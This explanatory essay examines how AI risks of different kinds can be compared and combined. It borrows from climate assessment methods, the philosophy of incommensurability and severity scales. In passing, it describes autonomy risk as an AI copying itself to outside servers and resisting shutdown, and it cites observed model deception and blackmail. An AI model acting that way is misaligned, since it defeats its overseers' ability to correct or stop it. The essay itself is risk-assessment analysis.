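# Comparing and aggregating very different kinds of AI risk: what climate assessment offers

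## What it means to compare and combine risks of different kinds

An AI risk assessment is a written judgment of what harms AI may cause, how severe they would be and how likely they are. Lawmakers increasingly ask for these assessments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points to the EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. All three recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess large-scale risks, but they largely leave open how to do it.

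One open question is how to treat harms that have almost nothing in common. Suppose an assessor has to brief a minister on four risks: an AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals, an AI system that escapes its operators' control, mass job loss, and a slow erosion of public trust. The assessor can measure the harm from the cyberattack in ransom payments and cancelled operations. The escape, on the scale that worries people, has no precedent. Economists can count the lost jobs. The loss of trust shows up, if at all, as a drift in survey answers over many years. The minister will ask which of these is worst, and may also ask how bad they are together, which is much harder to answer. Climate assessors have worked on a similar problem for more than three decades, with harms such as flooded coasts, failed harvests and dying coral reefs, and AI assessors could borrow some of their methods.

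### The four kinds of AI risk

The minister's entries are examples of four broad kinds of risk. A list very close to this one comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who published it in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, with a population of 50 million, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The answer has five parts. Two of them concern deliberate misuse, and treating those two as one leaves four:

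- Autonomy risk: an AI system acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend, for instance by copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown.
- Misuse risk: the system does as it is told, and the people giving the orders want to destroy something or seize power. A criminal group that uses AI to break into hospital networks is an example.
- Economic risk: the harm comes through peaceful and lawful use, as when AI takes over so much paid work that mass unemployment follows.
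- Indirect risk: the speed of change destabilises society without anyone intending it, as when people gradually stop believing news, courts or election results.

The evidence for these risks is very uneven. For misuse, Amodei later pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, as perhaps the most emblematic sign that advanced models endanger banks, infrastructure and national security. For autonomy, the essay relies on behaviour such as deception and blackmail, and on an argument about what the same tendencies could lead to in far more capable systems. Amodei adds that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

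Specialists who build numerical risk models have not covered the full range of AI risks either. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, restrict their research agenda to catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and exclude job displacement. Even within those limits, they find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or systematically comparing their importance.

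### Risk as climate assessors define it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done more than any other body to organise climate risks. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created it in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy, and it now has 195 member countries. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer experts assess the thousands of papers that scientists publish each year, in three working groups that cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Experts and governments then review the drafts. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) describes the results as policy-relevant without being policy-prescriptive, meaning that the reports set out risks and options but do not tell governments what to do. The governments' role gives the reports authority but also exposes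 the panel to their disputes. The US administration announced in January 2026 that it intended to withdraw, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in December, after months of stalemate, the members agreed a budget for 2027 but put off until March the dispute over when the next assessment reports should appear.

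IPCC authors long used the word "risk" in different ways, so a group of them wrote guidance to make its use consistent in the most recent full assessment. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", and adds that people with different values will judge those consequences differently. Because risk means more than probability, an author who means only that wildfires will become more probable should say that. An adverse effect that is certain to occur counts as a trade-off, not a risk.

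When climate change itself does the damage, risk arises from hazard, exposure and vulnerability acting together. The hazard is the damaging event or trend, exposure is the presence of people or things in its way, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. In Reisinger and colleagues' example of flooding, the hazard is how often floods come and how high they rise, exposure depends on the terrain and what people have built there, and vulnerability depends on how well they built it and whether anyone warns them. Floods can become more frequent while flood damage falls, if people move away or strengthen their defences, so a count of floods alone cannot show whether risk has changed.

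The scheme also fits the hospital attack fairly well. The hazard is the number and skill of AI-assisted attackers, exposure is the set of hospitals whose systems they can reach, and vulnerability is old software and missing backups. For job loss, the hazard is cheap AI that performs a given task, exposure is the number of people who earn their living from that task, and vulnerability is their lack of savings or other work. Splitting up a risk this way shows where two assessors disagree and separates what they know from what they are guessing. Weaver, Moss and colleagues (2017), in *Reframing climate change assessments around risk*, ask climate assessors to keep uncertainty about the climate apart from uncertainty about society's vulnerability. Nobody can be sure how hurricanes will behave over this century, for example, but many coasts are already clearly vulnerable to them. Similarly, assessors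 can tell that a hospital lacks backups without knowing what future attackers will be able to do.

The three-part scheme fits AI risk poorly in two places. First, unlike a flood, an attacker, whether human or machine, looks for the hospital with the weakest defences, so the hazard depends partly on the vulnerability. Second, the IPCC guidance does not apply the scheme to risks that come from responses to climate change, such as a policy that fails or does damage elsewhere, because the climate may play no direct part in them. Much of the indirect category of AI risk is similar. If people stop trusting genuine recordings because fakes exist, the harm comes from their response to AI, and it is hard to separate the hazard from the vulnerability.

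The same percentage can also reflect either variation in outcomes or uncertainty about the world. An insurer with ten years of ransomware claims knows that losses vary from year to year. More records would sharpen its estimate of the average, but next year's losses would still vary. A 10 percent chance that some future AI system escapes control mostly reflects uncertainty about the world, because the assessor does not know how such systems will behave. One good experiment might move the figure to 1 percent or to 60. Jackson and colleagues note that in catastrophic AI risk people contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. If two risks on the minister's page are both marked "10 percent", the minister may therefore need a reserve fund for one and research for the other.

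### Comparing, ranking and aggregating

To compare two risks is to judge which is worse in some stated respect. To rank several is to put them in order, and this requires the separate comparisons to fit together: if the first is worse than the second and the second worse than the third, the first must be worse than the third. Aggregation combines several risks into one overall judgment. (The word also covers combining the judgments of several experts about one risk, which is another task with its own difficulties.)

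How far an assessor can compare and combine risks depends on the scale used to measure them. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second, third. A cardinal scale has a unit, so it also gives the size of the differences. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains the two main types of cardinal scale with a thermometer and a yardstick. The Fahrenheit scale is an interval scale. Boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero point is arbitrary. Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

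Adding harms together requires a common unit of measurement. Suppose an assessor sorts harms into four levels of severity, numbered 1 to 4 only to show their order. One scenario contains two harms at level 3, and another contains one at level 4 and one at level 1. The sums are 6 and 5, so the first scenario looks worse. But the assessor could just as well have labelled the top level 10. The order of the harms would stay the same, but the sums would become 6 and 11, and the second scenario would look worse only because the label changed.

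Deaths and dollars each have a ratio scale, but they do not share one, and weakened elections probably have no scale beyond a rough order. Chang reserves *incommensurable* for values that have no common unit and *incomparable* for values that cannot be ranked at all. (Usage varies, and many philosophers call two items "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good.) Values without a common unit can still be comparable, though the two ideas are easily confused. A person can be sure that a week-long blackout is worse than a delayed train without having a unit of badness. Chang also allows for imprecise units, with which an assessor might be able to say only that one harm is between two and ten times as bad as another.

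Chang also insists that every comparison must be made in some particular respect, which she calls a "covering consideration". Two careers may not be comparable for well-being but may be easy to compare for financial security. Likewise, mass job loss and an escaped AI system may not be comparable overall, but most people could say which would be harder to reverse. The IPCC guidance already asks its authors to describe an adverse consequence by its magnitude, reversibility and distribution, and any of these can serve as a covering consideration. The panel's five "Reasons for Concern", its broad categories of climate risk, also keep different kinds of harm separate. Aristotle doubted that money could measure every value, but he thought a stipulated currency might still do for practical purposes. Money values and weights remain the usual way to force different harms into a single total.

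### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether some harms truly cannot be ranked as worse, better or equal, or only look that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the best-known case, from Joseph Raz in 1986, in which a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. That does not seem right either, so the two original careers were not equal.

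In Chang's general version of the argument, A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is slightly better than A but still not better than B. If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equal, and none of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

The same reasoning applies to harms. Let A be a future in which AI costs two million people their jobs, and B one in which a third of voters stop believing election results. Many people would hesitate to call either worse. Now let A+ be a future in which 1,990,000 people lose their jobs. A+ is certainly less bad than A, since ten thousand more people keep their jobs. Yet hardly any of the people who hesitated would now say that B is worse than A+.

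One reply is that the two futures have a definite ranking, but people hesitate because they do not know enough to see it. This is often a fair description of AI risks, since assessors know so little about either outcome. But the argument does not depend on missing facts, because a person could know all the facts about both futures and still hesitate. A defender of the reply must then say that the person does not know how much the outcomes matter, and it is unclear what research would supply that knowledge.

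John Broome and others trace the difficulty to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question because "bald" has no sharp border. "Worse than" may have similar borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that A is worse than B. This view is appealing because it explains the difficulty using only vagueness, which everyone already accepts exists. Broome's stronger claim, that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, is less well supported because it relies on a principle about comparatives to which critics have found many counterexamples.

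Chang herself thinks the list of three relations is too short. Two items can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step along the line cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. This looks uncomfortably like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Parity may well exist, but this argument is not a reliable proof of it.

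An assessor does not have to settle this dispute, but it affects how to handle two harms that are hard to compare. If the first reply is right, the assessor needs more evidence or reflection. If the second is right, the assessor needs a sharper definition of "worse", which will be partly a choice. If the two harms are on a par, no further fact would show which is worse, and someone with the authority to choose must do so.

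### Rankings with gaps

On any of these views, assessors can still rank many pairs of risks. They don't need a theory of value to see that fifty lost jobs are less bad than a country in which nobody believes election results. They can rank the clear pairs and leave the hard ones open, which gives a partial ranking.

A simple rule settles some comparisons: if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect and better in one, it is better overall. Brian Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many well-known authors write "not worse" in place of "at least as good". When some outcomes are on a par or incommensurable, this looser rule can produce a cycle in which each outcome is ranked better than the next and the last better than the first. The three-region example below shows such a cycle. Each plan leaves every region with one harm, and job losses are neither better than,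 worse than, nor equal to either degree of lost trust.

| Plan | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | mild loss of trust | job losses | greater loss of trust |
| Y | greater loss of trust | mild loss of trust | job losses |
| Z | job losses | greater loss of trust | mild loss of trust |

Plan X is better than Y for the North and not worse for the Centre or the South, so the loose rule ranks X above Y. It also ranks Y above Z, because of the Centre, and Z above X, because of the South. These rankings form a cycle, although all three plans contain the same harms, distributed differently across the regions. The strict rule does not count job losses as "at least as good" as lost trust, so it avoids the cycle by leaving the three plans unranked.

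A minister can act on a ranking that leaves some risks unranked against each other. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which requires an option at least as good as all the others, from maximising, which requires only that no other option is better. When the top risks are unranked against each other, the minister may be unable to optimise but can still maximise, and may justifiably fund protection against either of two such risks. But a series of these choices can leave a government worse off, even if each one is defensible. For example, it might move money from cyber defence to job retraining one year, then back the next year to a slightly worse cyber programme. Broome's answer is that whoever reverses an earlier choice must openly disown it. A government can do that only if someone has recorded which pairs it left unranked and what it chose.

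## Grouping harms without a common currency

The IPCC began grouping climate risks because the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but does not define how much interference is dangerous. For its 2001 report, the panel asked Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues what science could contribute to the answer. In their chapter, *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern*, they declined to name a dangerous level of warming. They argued that danger depends on how harmful the effects are and how unacceptable people find them, and that the second is a value judgment. So they tried to arrange the evidence in a way that let readers judge for themselves.

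### Why the authors gave up on a single number

Cynthia Rosenzweig, who co-wrote the chapter, later helped to write its history, *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues). *Burning Embers* recounts that the team of physical, biophysical and social scientists debated how to describe the level of risk and concluded that one measure could not capture it. The number of people affected and the damage to ecosystems mattered as well as global economic gains and losses. The panel's overall summary that year, which governments approved paragraph by paragraph, likewise states that no single indicator, such as money, captures the range of relevant risks (Watson, Albritton and colleagues, *Climate Change 2001*, 2001).

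Adding up harms in money can hide who loses, even where every harm has a price. Smith and colleagues expected that up to about 2°C of further warming would change world economic output by a few percent at most, perhaps for the better, but would leave most people worse off. Both could happen if, for example, one billion people in rich countries each gained 200 dollars while five billion people in poorer countries each lost 30. The total would be a gain of 50 billion dollars, although five in every six people would have lost money. An analyst could give more weight to the losses of the poor, but Smith and colleagues warned that any such weights are "necessarily subjective".

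Smith and colleagues had two reasons for not merging everything into one overall figure. First, the computer models that aimed to combine all the effects left out damage to unique ecosystems and had only begun to cover abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Better models could fill these gaps. Second, they doubted whether a merged figure would be "appropriate", and that doubt would remain even with better models because it concerns the value judgments inside the total. They left the combining to climate policymakers.

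In the next full report, Schneider, Semenov and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing key vulnerabilities and the risk from climate change*, also wrote that no single metric could describe the diversity of the most serious climate problems or determine their ranking. Only two of the nineteen authors had worked on the 2001 chapter, so a mostly different group had reached the same view.

### The five Reasons for Concern

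The 2001 assessment used five categories, called the Reasons for Concern, instead of a total. Early drafts had only three: unique systems, aggregate impacts and large-scale singular events. Each category describes how one aspect of the damage changes as the global average temperature rises.

- **Unique and threatened systems** exist only in small areas, are very sensitive to climate, and may suffer damage that nobody can repair. Coral reefs are an example, and the authors expected them to bleach even with a small amount of warming. Small island states and some Indigenous communities also belong here.
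- **Extreme weather events** include floods, droughts, heatwaves and tropical storms. Damage can rise steeply once a flood exceeds the level that engineers designed a defence to withstand.
- **Distribution of impacts** concerns who is harmed. The authors expected a small amount of warming to hurt the economies of many developing countries while helping those of many developed ones.
- **Global aggregate impacts** are worldwide totals in a single metric. The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* gives financial loss, lives affected and species lost as possible metrics, so even this category can produce several totals that nobody can add together.
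- **Large-scale singular events** are abrupt, drastic or irreversible changes in physical or ecological systems. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, for instance, the sea would rise by about five metres.

These categories are of different types. The first is defined by what is harmed, extreme weather and singular events are kinds of event, and distribution and aggregate impacts are two ways of looking at any harm. A single cyclone that strikes a small island state therefore falls under four of the five headings: it is extreme weather, threatens a unique society, hits people who are poorer than average, and adds to the global total.

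This is a less serious fault here than it would be in a budget, where each dollar must appear once, because Smith and colleagues wanted each category to serve on its own as a possible basis for judging what is dangerous. They never meant readers to add up the categories, which would count the cyclone several times. An ambassador from the island can look at unique systems and distribution, a finance minister can look at aggregate impacts, and neither has to accept the other's weights.

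The choice of these particular five is harder to defend. They come from the existing debates and literature on climate risk, not from a principle that would explain why there are five and not seven. Zommers and colleagues report that when the 2007 authors revisited the framework, some critics objected that the choice of categories depended too heavily on expert judgment, which seems a fair complaint. Still, keeping the same imperfect list lets readers see how the judgments have changed over two decades, because the panel has reassessed all five categories in each later full report, as Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*.

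### Seven criteria for choosing what matters

Categories help to sort risks, but they do not show which of the thousands of possible climate harms deserve a place in the report. The 2007 report therefore used seven criteria to identify "key vulnerabilities", those that merit particular attention from policymakers.

*Magnitude* combines the scale of a harm, such as the number of people affected, with its intensity. *Timing* covers how soon and how quickly the harm arrives, since people are less able to prepare for a sudden change. *Persistence and reversibility* distinguishes temporary harms, such as a bad season, from permanent ones, such as an extinction. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is, and it is paired with the assessors' *confidence* in their estimate. *Potential for adaptation* is how much people or ecosystems can do to limit the damage. Farmers can often adjust, but there is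 no realistic way to save many local species once the climate no longer suits them. *Distribution* covers which regions and groups suffer. *Importance* is how much the threatened thing matters, for instance whether a forest is the only home of a rare species.

According to Zommers and colleagues, the assessors applied only the first six criteria and left the seventh, importance, to policymakers. Societies value the same forest differently, and no measurement will show which of them is right. But the line between the sixth and seventh criteria is not sharp. Schneider and colleagues listed fairness in distribution and assumptions about adaptation among the value-laden parts of the assessment, and they added that even choosing which factual criteria to use involves a value judgment. The difference is probably one of degree. Assessors can find out who lives on a flood plain and whether it has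 a sea wall before anyone asks what is fair or sufficient, whereas importance is almost entirely a value judgment.

A long table lists each vulnerability with the criteria that justified including it. Food supply was included because of distribution and magnitude, and human health because of those two plus timing and irreversibility. The table doesn't score or rank the vulnerabilities, but a reader who disagrees with an entry can see what to dispute.

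### From a hundred key risks to five categories

The 2014 report connected the criteria to the categories. By then the panel used the term "key risks" for climate risks that could become severe and that people have limited ability to adapt to. Specialists in each region and sector put forward 102 of them. The summarising chapter sorted these into eight groups, linked the groups to the five Reasons for Concern, and used them in judging how serious each Reason was. Zommers and colleagues explain that this made the process more consistent and easier to follow. A reader who doubted the verdict on, say, unique systems could now trace it to specific risks that specialists had named.

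The 2022 report took a similar approach to more than 120 key risks. In *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues describe how they reduced these to eight "representative key risks". Half of the chapter's authors first sorted the key risks independently, then the whole team discussed the results, and about twenty authors from other chapters commented on the proposed list. The eight concern low-lying coasts, ecosystems, critical infrastructure, living standards, health, food, water, and peace and migration. Like the Reasons for Concern, they are a mixture, since coasts are places and food is a need. They also overlap, since a drought that ruins a harvest belongs under both water and food. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they managed the overlap without eliminating it. A diagram in the IPCC report shows the links between the key risks, the eight groups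 and the five Reasons for Concern.

In 2022, O'Neill and colleagues also changed the criteria to magnitude, likelihood, timing and the ability to respond. They treated irreversibility as part of magnitude, along with the chance that a harm will cross a tipping point or set off further harms elsewhere. Distribution was no longer a separate criterion, although they still reported which groups were most exposed. They refused to judge importance, which had been an explicit criterion in 2014, noting that a historic building or a commuter railway may matter greatly to some people and very little to others.

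The eight groups are of limited use for comparing risks because their severity judgments are not on one scale. A separate team assessed each group and decided, within common guidelines, what "severe" should mean for it. A severe risk to coasts and a severe risk to health may therefore not be equally bad. The grouping does make each judgment easier to find and check.

### How AI researchers group risks

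The most thorough attempt to organise AI risks is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. To sort them, they took the existing scheme that fitted best and revised it whenever a risk would not go in. They ended with seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
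- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the subdomains to compare risks, so faults in the list can carry over into the comparisons.

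Some of the subdomains overlap. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, whether the harm then comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the case fits both, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Slattery and colleagues put each risk under the single most relevant heading. This works for cataloguing risks, but less well when experts rate the two headings separately. Some experts may have the same bioweapon in mind both times, and a minister who sees both headings near the top of a list may take them for two unrelated threats.

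The list also mixes causes with harms. "Competitive dynamics" is the race among developers and states to build and use AI quickly, which according to its definition makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The race harms people through those systems, for example when one leaks their medical records or helps a criminal, and each of those harms already has its own heading. "Governance failure" has the same problem. The equivalent in climate assessment would be to list "countries burning coal to keep up with their rivals" as a sixth Reason for Concern, alongside harms such as dying reefs. The IPCC avoided this by measuring all five categories against temperature, which keeps the cause out of the list of effects.

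Slattery and colleagues noticed that some earlier classifications sorted risks by cause and others by hazard or harm, and they built a second scheme for causes. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. This scheme does not cover a race between companies, which is perhaps why they listed the race among the harms. A better arrangement would take it off that list and record it as something that makes many of the other risks more likely.

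Omissions are harder to spot than overlaps. Because the repository draws on earlier documents, it can contain only risks that somebody has already written down. On average, those documents mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned them all. The loss of a shared sense of reality, which is close to the minister's worry about public trust, accounts for only 1 percent of the entries, but that figure measures how much researchers have written about the risk, not how dangerous it is.

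A list of risks and a list of harms can also fail to match. The 24 subdomains of risk include the welfare of AI systems, in case some of these systems can suffer. But when Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate severity, none of the ten areas of harm on the form directly covered harm to an AI system. They told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. The form also omitted harm to animals, and none of the 24 subdomain definitions mentions it.

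Under the Reasons for Concern, assessors ask how every harm is distributed. The repository instead lists unfairness as several separate risks, such as AI tools that work worse for some groups and an unfair division of AI's benefits. An assessor who follows the list will examine who loses from biased software, but nothing in it prompts them to ask who loses from cyberattacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses far fewer categories. Singer and Munga (2026), introducing it for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describe it as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from the widespread use of AI. Misuse goes in the first category, loss of control in the second and job loss in the third. This scheme is cleaner because it sorts every risk by how the harm comes about. Some cases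 still fit two categories. If a chatbot's safeguards fail and it helps a criminal, the event is both a malfunction and malicious use. It is also hard to infer much about the harm itself from its category. A hospital network outage is equally bad for patients whether a criminal or a faulty AI tool caused it, yet the two cases fall in different categories.

### The seven criteria applied to two AI risks

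Neither AI scheme shows the minister which risks deserve most attention. The 2007 criteria might help, since most of them are not specific to climate. The table shows how they apply to two risks from the minister's list.

| Criterion | AI-assisted attack on hospitals | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Number of hospitals hit, operations cancelled, patients harmed | Number of workers displaced, income each one loses |
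| Timing | Damage within hours | Damage over years |
| Persistence and reversibility | Computers recover; dead patients and leaked records do not | Some workers find other jobs; some occupations may never return |
| Likelihood and confidence | Past attacks offer some guide, though methods change | No close precedent |
| Potential for adaptation | Backups, software updates, spare capacity elsewhere | Retraining, income support |
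| Distribution | Worst for patients with no other hospital nearby | Worst for certain trades and towns; owners and customers may gain |
| Importance | For policymakers | For policymakers |

Magnitude can also be used to compare AI harms, but job loss needs a baseline because people lose jobs every month for reasons unrelated to AI. Climate assessors had the same problem with poverty and disease, and Schneider and colleagues handled it by counting only the effects that climate change adds to an assumed path of development. An AI assessor would have to state how many of the lost jobs would have disappeared without AI, and critics could then challenge that number.

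In judging the timing of a harm, how fast it happens matters more than the date. If AI removes three million jobs over thirty years, or 100,000 a year, retirement may absorb much of the loss, but it would absorb far less if the same jobs went in three years, at a million a year. Some of the damage could also become unavoidable long before anyone sees it, as with an ice sheet that keeps melting after the warming that destabilised it. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does their work, the shortage of experienced staff may appear only a decade later.

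Likelihood is the most awkward of the six factual criteria because the assessor has to fix the size of the event before giving a probability. Criminals will almost certainly attack some hospital next year, but they are much less likely to close a third of a country's hospitals for a week. Mass job loss also needs a specified size, since "mass" could mean 2 percent of workers or 40 percent.

Adaptation works differently when the threat comes from people or from a technology that keeps improving. Since attackers seek out the weakest defences, one hospital's new safeguards may only send them to another. Retraining helps a translator only if AI cannot soon do the new job too. Schneider and colleagues advise assessors to ask whether a measure is technically possible and whether people have the money and incentive to adopt it. That advice applies to hospitals, where managers know about backups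 but some lack the staff to maintain them.

Considering the distribution of harms and benefits probably adds most to the assessment of job loss. AI could raise total output, through cheaper services and higher profits, while making millions of workers poorer. An assessment that reported only the total would show a benefit, just as a small amount of warming could appear harmless in global economic totals even if it left most people worse off. The total is less misleading for the hospital attack, because hardly anyone except the criminals gains.

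The IPCC could leave the judgment of importance to policymakers because it was writing for governments that had asked for the report and would review it. AI companies write many of their own risk assessments, and no comparable group of governments is ready to make that judgment. A company already makes part of it when it chooses which risks to cover. It could follow the 2007 table by stating which criteria led it to include each risk, and do the same for the risks it considered but left out.

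## Severity scales that span deaths, money and institutions

The seven criteria describe each harm in its own terms. A minister may still want to know whether the hospital attack is as bad as the job losses, and many assessors answer this with a severity scale. They choose a few levels, from trivial to disastrous, and specify how many deaths, how much financial loss or how much damage to elections counts as each level. They can then report, for example, that both risks are "level 4".

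The designers of a severity scale compare different kinds of harm when they fill in its rows. If they set the lower threshold of one level at 100 deaths or a loss of $100 million, they judge the two to be about equally bad, and everyone who uses the scale accepts that judgment, often without noticing. Like money in Aristotle's account, the scale makes unlike things comparable by convention, and it is only as good as the match between the entries in each row.

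### The rubric of the 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues needed a scale of this kind to compare 24 AI risks. Their rubric has five levels and ten areas of harm. Five areas are physical or financial: injury and death, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The other five are harmful content, differential treatment, and damage to people's rights, to democratic norms and to privacy. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely each was over the next five years. Three of the ten columns look like this in shortened form:

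| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
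| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" |

Some rows are hard to accept. An authoritarian takeover shares level 4 with a loss of $100 million, which a large company can survive. Election interference shares level 2 with a loss of $10,000. The top row's full entry for financial loss describes an "economic collapse" that starts at $100 billion, which is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

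The ratio between the deaths and money columns also varies. Level 4 begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death, and ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Level 5 then begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The designers were not trying to put a price on life, but their thresholds make it much easier for a costly risk to reach level 4 than for a deadly one to pass through it.

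Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several flaws. They originally set the lower limit of the catastrophic level at $10 billion. In a pilot, six experts thought aloud as they used the scale, which showed that this limit was too low because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Earlier work on global catastrophes also tended to start at $100 billion or more. The team raised the limit to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The column for property damage has the same gap. Extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap. Level 4 would then have covered a thousandfold range of losses, still less than the ten-thousandfold range it covers for deaths.

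The table of anchors also does not specify whether a loss means one event or a total. Fraud that costs $12 billion a year adds up to $60 billion over the five years of the survey, which falls in the gap. At $24 billion a year, the total is $120 billion, which counts as catastrophic even if no single event was.

The scale's most important flaw for comparing different kinds of risk is that its top level, 5, may group harms of very different severity. It places "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a regime that nobody can remove, alongside 1 million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong closer to 100 million. An expert who thinks lock-in is a hundred times worse than 1 million deaths can't show this, because there is no level above 5.

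Each expert also had to combine ten columns into a single set of percentages. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps money because it is easy to count. If two experts both gave a risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, one may have pictured a $150 billion loss and the other a million deaths. The team also warns that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching these thresholds than a gradual social change, which could move the minister's cyberattack up the ranking and the loss of public trust down.

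### The CSET framework

The rubric's ten columns match a list from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harms into tangible ones, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which usually cannot be observed directly. The five physical and financial areas count as tangible, and the other five as intangible. The paper also separates harm that has happened from harm that nearly happened or reasonably could.

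The framework has no severity levels. Hoffmann and Frase left both severity and spread for future work, and noted that research on measuring them was still under way, especially for intangible harm. The levels in the Delphi rubric therefore probably come more from its other source, a set of severity scales that the researcher Simon Mylius published in 2024.

CSET had good reason to wait. When its annotators reviewed about 100 AI incidents, they disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones, even when the only question was whether any harm had occurred. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would count the distress of the fans or the referee as harm. Trained annotators who can't agree on whether a harm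 exists will probably find it even harder to agree on which of five severity levels to give it.

Hoffmann and Frase also allow one incident to count under several headings. A system the Dutch tax authority used to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused thousands of families. Many fell into debt, which counts as financial loss, and the system accused immigrant families disproportionately, which counts as differential treatment. CSET's method records both harms, whereas an expert using the Delphi rubric would have to combine them into one rating.

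### The UK National Risk Register

Governments have used severity scales for emergencies of many kinds. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 risks, from earthquakes to attacks on gas pipelines. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations. They score its impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. They then combine the scores into one.

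The register gives thresholds for deaths, casualties and economic cost. Two of the three are shown here:

| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

This scale has no gap between its money levels, and its steps are far more regular than those of the Delphi rubric. From one level to the next, deaths rise about fivefold and costs tenfold, so the implied price of a death rises from about £1 million at the bottom of level 1 to about £10 million at the bottom of level 5. In the Delphi rubric, the implied price falls as severity increases. Neither team explains the exchange rate it uses between deaths and money.

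The top levels also describe events of very different sizes. An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people would be level 5 on the UK scale, where that level is also called "catastrophic", but level 4 in the Delphi study. The UK scale suits planning for floods and rail crashes, but it is of little use for comparing extreme AI risks because 2,000 deaths and 2 million deaths get the same score.

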